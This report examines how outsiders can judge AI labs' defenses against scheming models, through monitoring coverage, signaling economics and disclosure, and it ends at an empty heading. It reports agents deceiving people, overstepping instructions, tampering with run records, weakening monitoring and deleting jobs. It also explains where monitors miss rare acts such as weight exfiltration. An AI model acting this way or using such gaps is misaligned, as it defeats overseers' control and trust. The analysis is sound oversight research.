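# What outside observers can infer about an AI lab's defenses against scheming models

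## What is there to defend against, and what can an outsider see?

An AI model is scheming if it pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also use them internally to write code, run experiments and help train their successors. A scheming model could do harm there before the public ever uses it. A company's preparedness is its ability to prevent, notice and limit such harm, whether or not it has a scheming model.

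Regulators, investors, journalists and nonprofits have reason to ask how prepared a company is for scheming models. In this report, a rater is anyone who grades that preparation from outside the company. Raters almost never see the defenses themselves. They rely on what the company publishes and what becomes public when something goes wrong, with some help from the few outside evaluators that companies give access to.

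### Scheming, error and misuse

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint study with the evaluation group Apollo Research, compares scheming to a stock trader breaking the law to earn more and then covering their tracks. To an onlooker, a trader who hides this well seems as law-abiding as an honest colleague and better at the job.

A model that deliberately plants a fault in its code and vouches for the code is scheming, but the same fault is an ordinary error if the model made it because the task was too hard. The two programs may be identical, so telling the cases apart requires knowing why the model wrote what it did, which is hard to establish even with full access.

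Misuse by people, such as an employee stealing a model or using it for private ends, is a separate danger from scheming by the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies, treats the two separately and does not cover failures caused by a model's lack of ability. It covers means, motive and opportunity for both rogue employees and rogue models, but the evidence differs. An employee's motive might show up in vetting or in a record of security violations. For a model, the evidence comes from "honeypot" tests, which offer it a tempting chance to misbehave, and from logs of what it has done in real work. Strict access controls help against both dangers, but background checks help only against rogue employees.

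METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the spring of 2026, found that agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions when a task was hard, in order to finish it or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. Some of the corner-cutting already fits the definition of scheming, since the agent conceals something its developers did not want. It would be more serious for a model to conceal things in pursuit of a lasting aim, but METR had no example of this from real use.

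An absence of examples is weak reassurance, though, because successful concealment would leave none. OpenAI and Apollo Research faced this problem when they trained two models not to scheme. They counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one model, o3, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the models more likely to recognize that they were being tested, and when the researchers edited that recognition out of a model's written reasoning, covert actions rose again. A low rate after training could therefore mean that a model has stopped scheming or that it has learned to hide it better.

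### Why a company's own use of its models matters

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models for its research, coding and operations, often before public release. Some writers restrict the term to systems that nobody outside the company can use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves out models that are sold to the public but also do sensitive work inside the company. They instead define internal deployment by the work a model does, such as generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. Their definition is more useful for judging defenses, because a model that anyone can buy may hold permissions inside the company that no customer would give it.

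Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, according to Delaney and colleagues. They think the gap has probably shortened since, but note that its length is often unknown. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, internally from February 24, 2026, and announced it on April 7. Companies also keep "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters that public versions have.

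A model's access during that time matters more than the number of weeks. Internal models, and the staff who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, security controls, private code and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). A scheming model with such access could corrupt the data or tests that shape its successor, and the damage could compound with each generation. It could also copy its own weights outside the company's control.

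Testing before release, long the standard safeguard, comes too late for any of this. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compared it with crash tests for cars, which make sense because the main danger is to the people who buy the cars. But a powerful model can endanger the public while still in training or while only employees use it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against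 efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected that limit to weaken substantially within months, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than the ones it examined.

### The parts of a defense

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) named three safeguards: monitoring, alignment and security. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend. It makes scheming less likely, but the rest of a defense has to work when alignment has failed.

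Monitoring means reviewing what agents do, and the reasoning they write, to notice misbehavior. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into three steps that can fail separately. The monitor has to cover the activity in question, recognize harm, and get a warning to a reviewer soon enough to matter. Much monitoring takes place after the fact, so even an accurate alarm may arrive when the harm is already done.

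The next defense is to limit what agents may do. Ideally, each agent gets only the tools, data, computing power and credentials that its task requires. For example, an agent that fixes bugs in one program does not need a password to the system that stores model weights.

Security measures still constrain an agent that ignores those limits. They include sandboxes (closed environments in which an agent can run code without reaching anything else) and controls on internet traffic. Conventional security is designed mainly to keep out thieves and hostile states. A scheming model starts within the lab's systems and has legitimate access, so the same measures must also protect against threats from inside.

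A company also needs a plan for responding to alerts, and OpenAI's is unusually specific. If its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, an alert pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A lab also needs people with the authority to stop a model and to keep it stopped when that is expensive. OpenAI did not say who, if anyone, could overrule the teams it pages. It reported that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks that summer, and that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want a named senior employee to answer for evaluators' findings, and serious concerns to go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

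### Alignment, defenses and openness

People discussing AI companies often conflate whether a model is aligned, whether the defenses would hold if it were not, and whether the company is open about either. METR separates the first two, using different evidence to answer "Would AI agents attempt harmful actions?" and "Could attempted harmful actions succeed, given safeguards?"

How well a model behaves and how well a company monitors it are separate questions, and one answer can be reassuring when the other is not. If a company announces that its monitors caught forty agents tampering with their own tests, that is bad news about the agents but fairly good news about the monitors. If another company reports that its model almost never misbehaves in testing, the result doesn't show whether its monitors are excellent or whether it has any.

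Openness can also mislead outside observers, because a candid company gives critics more to fault. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the later, human stages of its monitoring. A competitor that publishes nothing on the subject may have done much more, or nothing at all, but a careless reader will criticize only Anthropic. Companies can also have legitimate reasons for silence. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues accept that details about safeguards could help rivals, attackers or a misaligned model itself, and they propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted third parties.

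Still, openness is the only one of the three that an outsider can observe directly, so anything a rater concludes about the other two depends on what the lab discloses.

### What outsiders can see

The best-known documents are safety frameworks, in which companies set out which risks trigger which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one. Nine of the frameworks defined capability levels that would call for new protections, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Most were about people misusing models for weapons or cyberattacks. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI named misalignment or loss of control among the threats they covered. That has begun to change. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers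 loss of control, which it defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Model documentation, usually a "system card" published with a new model, reports test results and sometimes inadvertently reveals other information. The February date for Mythos Preview comes from its system card.

A risk report goes further and makes an evidence-based case for how much risk a company's current models pose. Anthropic published one in August 2026, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) checked part of it against a private version and other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The section concerned AI that speeds up AI research, not scheming as such, but the review is a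 fair example of what an outside reviewer with better access can add.

Companies also make statements about security, often when describing their safeguards more broadly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring once staff begin to use a model. Incident reports are rarer, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organizations' systems.

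California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that covers risks from internal use, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Under SB 53, they must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. These requirements give outsiders limited information. California's periodic summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public, and Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan a company must follow. Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

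Finally, outsiders can consider what a lab's current and former employees say, including its chief executive. Such remarks are easy to make, but they can give a rater something to check later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. When the program began in November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that it appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

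### What normally stays inside

Outsiders can learn about a public product from customers' complaints and researchers' tests, and companies often fix problems that become embarrassing. Internal use produces no such signals, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, and governments and the public generally lack even basic visibility into it.

The gap differs for each part of a defense. Much of the right-hand column below comes from the records and systems that Charnock and colleagues would like on-site evaluators to examine.

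| Part of the defense | What a company may publish | What normally stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A description of the system, sometimes a catch rate | The running monitors, agents' logs, the rules that decide which activity gets a close look |
| Limits on agents | Permitted and forbidden uses | The permissions and credentials each agent really has |
| Security | Statements about isolation and testing | The settings in force today, records of attempted escapes |
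| Response plan | Alert procedures, accounts of some incidents | The queue of warnings and how staff dealt with earlier ones |
| Authority to stop | Names of committees, announced pauses | The arguments for and against stopping, and who prevailed |

Outsiders also can't see unreleased models unless a company chooses to share them. Even then, evaluators have mostly received remote access to query a version of the model, which lets them study the model but not the systems around it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. A company could build a replica of its systems for outsiders to test, but the outsiders would have trouble verifying that it matched the original, which changes constantly.

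### Who does the looking

A small group of organizations sees more than the rest of the public, or turns what is public into grades:

- METR put one staff member inside Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 to test its monitoring, the first embedded assessment (a review by outsiders with access like an employee's), and found previously unknown weaknesses.
- Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, joined METR for six days at OpenAI that summer to investigate an incident.
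- Apollo Research specializes in tests for scheming; under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI.
- Transluce investigates the behavior of AI systems, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is the remaining assessor in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.
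- The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models and safeguards, sometimes with non-public access.
- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades companies from outside in a regular scorecard, most recently Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

Evaluators who get inside cannot always share what they learn. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before it had approved the release of non-public information, and METR acknowledges holding back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR later returned to Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely share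 its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

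## What makes a signal hard to fake?

An AI company has good reason to claim that its defenses against scheming models are strong, whether or not they are, since customers, regulators and recruits may reward the claim if they can't check it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants and sellers of goods, and much of what they found applies to AI labs.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

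*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them, and so has to go by what they present, such as their education. But applicants choose how much education to get, so the less productive ones can try to pass for the more productive. The employer can use education to tell the two groups apart only if getting it takes the less productive applicants more money, time or effort.

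In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets y* units nets 2 − y*, which is less than the 1 they would get without education whenever y* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 whenever y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even if education teaches nobody anything useful. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

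An AI company's signal is hard to fake when it is easier to send for a company whose defenses work. Letting outsiders try to slip harmful actions past a company's monitoring takes staff time and carries some risk of leaks. A company with poor monitoring faces the same burdens and probably has to explain a bad result as well. By contrast, either kind of company can draft a written policy in a few weeks. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it stands for. An expensive signal can still be easy to fake. A company could spend $50 million on a safety institute, but so could a rival with equal funds and no monitoring.

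Spence also noted that a signal can be informative about one ability but not another. A rater might learn from a security certificate that a company is good at keeping thieves out, but learn little about how it contains its own models.

Employers in Spence's model see how their hires perform and correct their beliefs about education accordingly. A rater who gives too much credit for long policy documents may never find out, because the public rarely learns which companies were prepared. The mistake can also do harm. In Spence's example, if the two groups are equally large and nobody bothers with education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. If the employer instead requires 1.5 units of education for the higher wage, the less productive workers end up with 1 and the more productive with 1.25 after the cost of education, so everyone is worse off. Raters who reward the wrong things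 could likewise keep safety staff writing documents instead of improving monitors.

Cheap talk is as easy to produce when it is false as when it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose message influences what a receiver does, when the two may want different things. The sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under the paper's assumptions, the receiver learns more from the message when the two parties' interests are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical, and the receiver learns nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed.

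Like the public, AI companies don't want a scheming model loose in their systems, but they also want to look prepared whether or not they are. So a company's plain statement that its monitoring needs improvement is more believable than one saying its monitoring works well, because a company usually gains little by inventing a weakness.

Companies can fake many of their statements, but something discourages them from doing so. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models such cases, in which a liar may face a penalty after an audit, spend effort falsifying records or simply dislike lying. In the model, almost every sender exaggerates. Receivers expect this and discount what they hear, so they aren't fooled on average, but a sender who states the plain truth looks worse than they are. The senders with the most to boast about all make the same top claims, so receivers can't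 rank them. Likewise, if every AI company calls its safeguards "robust", a rater can't use the word to identify the best. Senders exaggerate less when the deterrents are stronger, so a rater does better to ask for something that would be hard or risky to misstate, such as a figure that an auditor will check.

### Four ways a signal can cost something

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender bears the cost.

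| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only on breaking a promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later actions can offset the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

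Costly signals do not all meet Spence's condition that the signal must cost an unprepared company more than a prepared one. A company suffers for making a promise only if it breaks it and others notice and respond, through fines, lost business or resignations. Sunk costs, which are paid up front, show that a company had money and was willing to spend it, but an unprepared company with as much money can build the same testing facility and ignore the results. Installment costs are harder to fake because the company has to keep paying, and outsiders get another chance to catch it each time. Reducible costs, which a company can offset later, can fit the condition very well. For example, a company can recoup what it spent on tools for inspecting a model's inner workings if it uses them to find faults, but not if it bought them for show.

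Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the same four kinds of signal to governments. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they identify two difficulties that AI companies share. The first is that the incentive to break a promise can grow after it is made. A state might promise restraint, wait until it has overwhelming power and then break its word, because the gains far exceed any damage to its reputation. Similarly, a lab gives up little by promising to halt development at some level of danger while its models are far below it. Once a model reaches that level, halting might mean giving up billions in revenue and a lead over competitors. The second difficulty is that leaders leave, and those who stay may change their minds, so a sincere promise from one chief executive is only modest evidence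 of what the company will do under the next.

Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that make an option difficult or impossible to take later. For instance, an AI company might build its systems so that no agent can start work unless a monitor is running. This guarantee would not depend on anyone's fear of punishment, but outsiders would still need a way to confirm that the company had put it in place.

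### How far should a signal move a rater?

The strength of a signal as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a prepared company is to send it as an unprepared one. The following example uses invented numbers and treats companies as either prepared or unprepared, though preparedness comes in degrees.

Suppose that 30 out of 100 labs are prepared. A rater who knows nothing else about a lab should think it 30% likely to be prepared. If 90% of prepared labs and 70% of unprepared ones publish a safety policy, then 27 prepared labs and 49 unprepared labs have one. Of these 76 labs, 27 are prepared, so learning that a lab has a policy should raise the rater's estimate only from 30% to about 36%.

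Now suppose that outsiders check every lab's defenses, and that 80% of prepared labs pass but only 10% of unprepared ones do. Then 24 prepared and 7 unprepared labs pass, so a lab that passes has about a 77% chance of being prepared (24 out of 31). The likelihood ratio is 8 for the check (80% divided by 10%) and about 1.3 for the policy. A rater can get the same answers by multiplying the starting odds, 30 to 70, by the ratio.

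| What the rater learns | Prepared labs | Unprepared labs | Chance the lab is prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a policy | 27 | 49 | 36% |
| It has no policy | 3 | 21 | 12.5% |
| It passed the check | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| It failed the check | 6 | 63 | 9% |

A rater learns more from a missing policy than from a published one, because almost every prepared lab has a policy. So checking for policies is a reasonable way to spot laggards but a poor way to find the best labs.

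The check is informative mainly because few unprepared labs pass it. If 30% of them passed, a pass would raise the rater's belief that a lab is prepared to only 53%, instead of the original 77%. If only the pass rate of prepared labs changed, rising to 100%, the original 77% would increase only to 81%. A rater who learns that a lab passed a test should therefore ask how often labs with bad defenses would pass it.

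A lab with both a policy and a pass would be about 82% likely to be prepared, but only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that among equally prepared labs, those with one are no more likely to have the other. Companies' documents often aren't independent. For example, when a system card repeats what the safety policy promised, the repetition gives the rater no new evidence.

The form of the evidence doesn't matter either. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that two signals with the same likelihood ratios should lead to the same beliefs, and that news is neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth. A hundred-page framework is therefore neutral news if a lab with weak defenses is as likely to write it as a lab with strong ones.

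Real raters don't have these percentages, since nobody has a list of labs known to be prepared. They can instead imagine a lab with no working monitors and ask how hard it would be for that lab to send the same signal.

### What silence means

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what buyers should conclude when a seller could reveal a product's quality and doesn't. Suppose a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many and cannot lie. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a higher price. A seller who says nothing must have none. Buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's words, so the seller does best to tell them everything. This holds even for a seller with no competitors, which matters in an industry with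 a handful of leading companies.

Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who has many pieces of evidence and can hold some back, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". In Milgrom's version where the buyer can take in only a few pieces, the salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A rater can read a system card the same way. If a company could have reported thirty tests of its monitors but reported only eight, the rater might suppose that any other results were no better than the weakest of the eight.

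If AI companies behaved like Grossman's seller, those with good defenses would publish the evidence, those with middling defenses would follow to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and only the worst would have nothing to gain by doing so. Economists call this unraveling. But real sellers often keep quiet, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, puts the reason first among the theoretical questions it addresses.

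Disclosure can be costly, for instance because competitors can use the information. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia that includes this cost. Silence can then mean that the news is bad, or that it is good but not good enough to be worth the cost of sharing. In a simplified version, suppose that a seller's box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and that revealing the number costs the seller the value of 10 apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples stay silent, and buyers expect a silent seller's box to hold 10 on average. A seller with exactly 20 does equally well either way, since 20 − 10 = 10. If disclosure costs 30 apples, every seller with fewer than 60 stays silent, and the average silent seller's box holds 30. At a cost of 50, nobody gains by disclosing, and buyers learn nothing from silence.

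More precise information has the opposite effect. Richarson (2001), in a note also titled *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports Verrecchia's later finding that companies disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding it does them more damage. If outsiders know that a company has carefully measured how often its monitors catch misbehavior, the company should expect them to see its silence as a bad sign.

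But outsiders often don't know what information a company has. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even facts whose disclosure would not affect their firms' future earnings. If some managers have no information to share, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. An AI company that has never published its monitors' catch rate may have measured a poor one, or it may never have measured it. Not having measured it would also be a bad sign, because a company that hasn't tested its monitoring is probably less prepared than one that has. Silence about incidents is harder to interpret, because a company with nothing to report may have had no incidents or may have failed to notice them.

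People tend to be too trusting when others withhold information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Raters of AI companies get very little such feedback.

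A lab may have good security reasons for staying silent about its defenses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for much deeper outside scrutiny, yet accepts that many details are legitimately confidential. Where publishing details would help attackers or a scheming model, a rater shouldn't treat silence about them as an admission of weak defenses.

When a company cites security as its reason for secrecy, that is weak evidence that its defenses are good. A company with excellent monitors doesn't want to help attackers, and one with poor monitors doesn't want to show them where to start, so both can sincerely give this reason. A rater can learn more from what the company keeps secret. Security may justify withholding a monitor's rules, but it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from learning who has the authority to shut a model down.

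Showing the sensitive parts to a few trusted outsiders harms a lab much less than publishing them, so fewer well-prepared labs have a reason to refuse, and a refusal is stronger evidence that a lab is unprepared. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of prepared labs and 80% of unprepared labs decline to publish their monitors' catch rate. An observer who thinks a lab is 30% likely to be prepared should lower that estimate only to 24% if the lab declines. If 10% of all prepared labs and 60% of all unprepared labs refuse both publication and a confidential review, a lab that refuses both is about 7% likely to be prepared.

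### Five tests for a claim

A rater can ask five questions of any claim that a company makes about its defenses:

1. Is it specific? Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because nobody knows what "best" means. "We closely monitor our agents" has the same fault. A claim that monitors review every action of the company's coding agents within an hour would at least say which agents, how much of their activity and how fast.

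2. Could anyone show it to be false? A specific claim may still be safe from contradiction if all the evidence stays inside the company. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts is specific, but outsiders would learn of a lapse only through a leak, an incident report or a reviewer with access to the records.

3. Who checked it? Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", but an outside reviewer's name isn't enough either. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, reviewers rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest, which is not yet feasible, could they rule out significant deception. Companies can also influence the timing, scope and publication of a review, so a rater should find out what the reviewers saw, who paid them and whether they were free to publish a bad result.

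4. What does lying cost? The answer depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the penalty. A $10 million fine that a liar has a 1% chance of paying amounts to an expected cost of $100,000, which a large AI company would hardly notice. The cost is higher if many employees know the truth and are free to talk, or if the company has to falsify detailed records to keep its story straight.

5. How soon does it expire? Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies change their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. The name of the committee that can stop a model may stay accurate for years. A catch rate measured on last spring's model is weak evidence about this winter's, which may be better at avoiding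 notice.

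## What does a published description of monitoring show?

Monitoring is a good test case for these questions because some companies now publish a fair amount about it. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public plan from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or xAI for controlling misaligned models inside the company, and only an early sketch from Google DeepMind. By August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both described monitoring that was already running.

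### What the companies have disclosed

Coverage is the share of a company's AI activity that its monitoring reaches. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report breaks coverage down by type of activity. The figures below come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report.

| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
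| Common agent software, when the model reasons at length | The model's output | All |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use, when the model reasons at length | The model's output | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The fuller kind of monitoring covers roughly half of the text from common agent software at some point. After a second automated stage filters out false alarms, researchers read, each week, about 50 records of agents' work. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all of its agents.

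According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI monitors "all standard internal coding agent deployments", and this monitoring covers whole conversations, including the agents' written reasoning. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute in a survey that it analyzes all internal use of its models for abnormal activity and keeps the logs for at least 30 days. As of June 2026, the institute had found no public plan from Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral for monitoring internal use.

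Other statements describe plans, unlike Anthropic's sampling rates, which describe a practice. In its April 2026 framework, Google DeepMind promises safeguards such as monitoring of written reasoning if it judges the risk from an internal deployment unacceptable without them. Meta promises reports on the risks of internal use that will draw on monitoring. Anthropic's policy also includes the goal of an "eyes on everything" state, in which AI would analyze logs of all critical development work, and a rater can use the August figures to see how far the company still was from that goal.

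Detection rates are harder to find than information about coverage. The Future of Life Institute's entries on internal monitoring give no detection rate for any of the nine companies it graded. A company can't work out a detection rate from its ordinary records, because it doesn't know about the cases its monitors missed. Someone has to plant bad behavior and count how much of it the monitors flag.

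The institute describes OpenAI's monitoring as "low-latency", which doesn't commit the company to any particular speed. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for critical alerts is far more specific. Anthropic's figure of 50 reviews a week indicates how much its researchers read but not how soon, and both monitors in its table work after the fact.

Companies have also reported some of what they found. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal workloads, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The agents' written reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Such reports show that a company is looking for misbehavior and sometimes finds it, but not what share it finds.

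### What makes a description informative

A company with no working monitors could still write "we review our agents' activity for signs of misbehavior." A rater who went by headline claims alone would rank Z.ai, which says it analyzes everything, above Anthropic, which says it reads 0.02% of some traffic. Z.ai may do exactly what it says, but its claim would also be true if the analysis were only a search for a few suspicious words, and its survey answer doesn't include enough detail for a rater to tell.

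A bare description also becomes less informative as more companies publish one. In 2025, hardly any companies had described their monitoring, so one that did had at least thought about the problem before most of its rivals. Leading companies have since published descriptions that a company lagging behind them can copy.

The most useful addition would be the total amount of AI activity, so that readers can tell what share is monitored. OpenAI's claim covers all "standard" coding agents, but a rater would need to know what makes an agent standard and how much of the company's AI activity is something other than coding. The unit of measurement also matters, because a company could monitor 99% of its agents' text and still miss a tenth of its agents if those agents write little. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists the claims that evaluators inside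 a company should test, starting with whether monitors run in every internal setting.

Companies can also disclose what their monitoring does not cover. Anthropic disclosed that its after-the-fact monitoring does not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters, where an unmonitored agent had deleted a large number of jobs. An unprepared company would find such a disclosure awkward to copy, because it would need an inventory of its own agents to know where its monitoring stops, and would then have to publish the gaps. Anthropic described some specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version of its report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data.

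A measured miss rate is better evidence about monitoring than a count of incidents caught. A company that reports catching 40 incidents last quarter may have had 41 incidents or 4,000. If the company plants 200 harmful actions and reports that its monitors missed 30, outsiders know the miss rate on those tests. They can also ask who designed the tests and whether the people who built the monitors knew about them in advance.

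Dated updates let a rater see whether a company reports bad numbers as well as good ones. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, had sections on several kinds of internal monitoring. The company wrote in April that it hoped to improve coverage, and it published the sampling rates in August. Outsiders can tell whether coverage rose if the next report uses the same categories, but they should ask for an explanation if the categories change and the low figures disappear.

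OpenAI published such a correction when it told the Future of Life Institute that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models during training, to a limited extent. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less useful. OpenAI said that it had fixed the error and found no clear evidence of damage. This is hard for outsiders to check, but a company with no interest in the problem would probably not have found the error, let alone published it.

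### From three good figures to one mediocre one

The share of harmful actions that monitoring stops in time depends on coverage, detection and response multiplied together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents take 1,000 harmful actions. Monitoring covers 90% of these actions, the monitors flag 95% of those covered, and staff handle 80% of the alerts in time to prevent the harm. Monitoring then prevents the harm from 684 of the 1,000 actions.

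| Stage | Success rate | Harmful actions remaining in the process | Failures at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Detection | 95% | 855 | 45 |
| Response in time | 80% | 684 | 171 |

The company stops about 68% of the harmful actions, even though each of its three figures is at least 80%. The detection rate is the most impressive figure, but missed detections account for only 45 of the 316 failures. A perfect monitor would raise the total to 72%, while handling 95% of alerts in time would raise it to 81%. Anthropic's admission that it has not extensively evaluated the human stages of its monitoring is therefore important, because a company can lose much of the value of a good monitor at those stages.

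A 68% detection rate can be enough when an agent takes the same shortcut every day, because staff will almost certainly notice within a couple of weeks and can then deal with the cause. But an agent that needs to succeed only once, for example in copying its own weights out of the company, has nearly a one-in-three chance of doing so.

The same distinction helps in judging Anthropic's low sampling rates. A monitor that reads 0.2% of traffic has a 1 in 500 chance of seeing any particular action. But if agents do the same thing 1,000 times, it has about an 86% chance of seeing it at least once. Light sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover bad behavior that a model repeats often, provided the monitor recognizes it, but it will almost always miss a single rare act.

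A detection rate is also an estimate. If the 95% comes from a monitor catching 95 of 100 harmful actions in testing, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from roughly 89% to 98%. The monitor could plausibly miss anywhere from one harmful action in fifty to one in nine.

More tests narrow the range of plausible true catch rates. With 950 catches in 1,000 tests, the range would run from about 93.5% to 96%. Even a perfect score on 100 tests is compatible with a true rate of about 96%, so a rater needs the number of tests as well as the percentage a company reports.

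The interval accounts only for sampling error, and it applies to a scheming model only if the planted actions resemble what that model would do. If the testers' attempts were easier to catch than the model's would be, the true detection rate could be far below 89%, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

### When averages mislead

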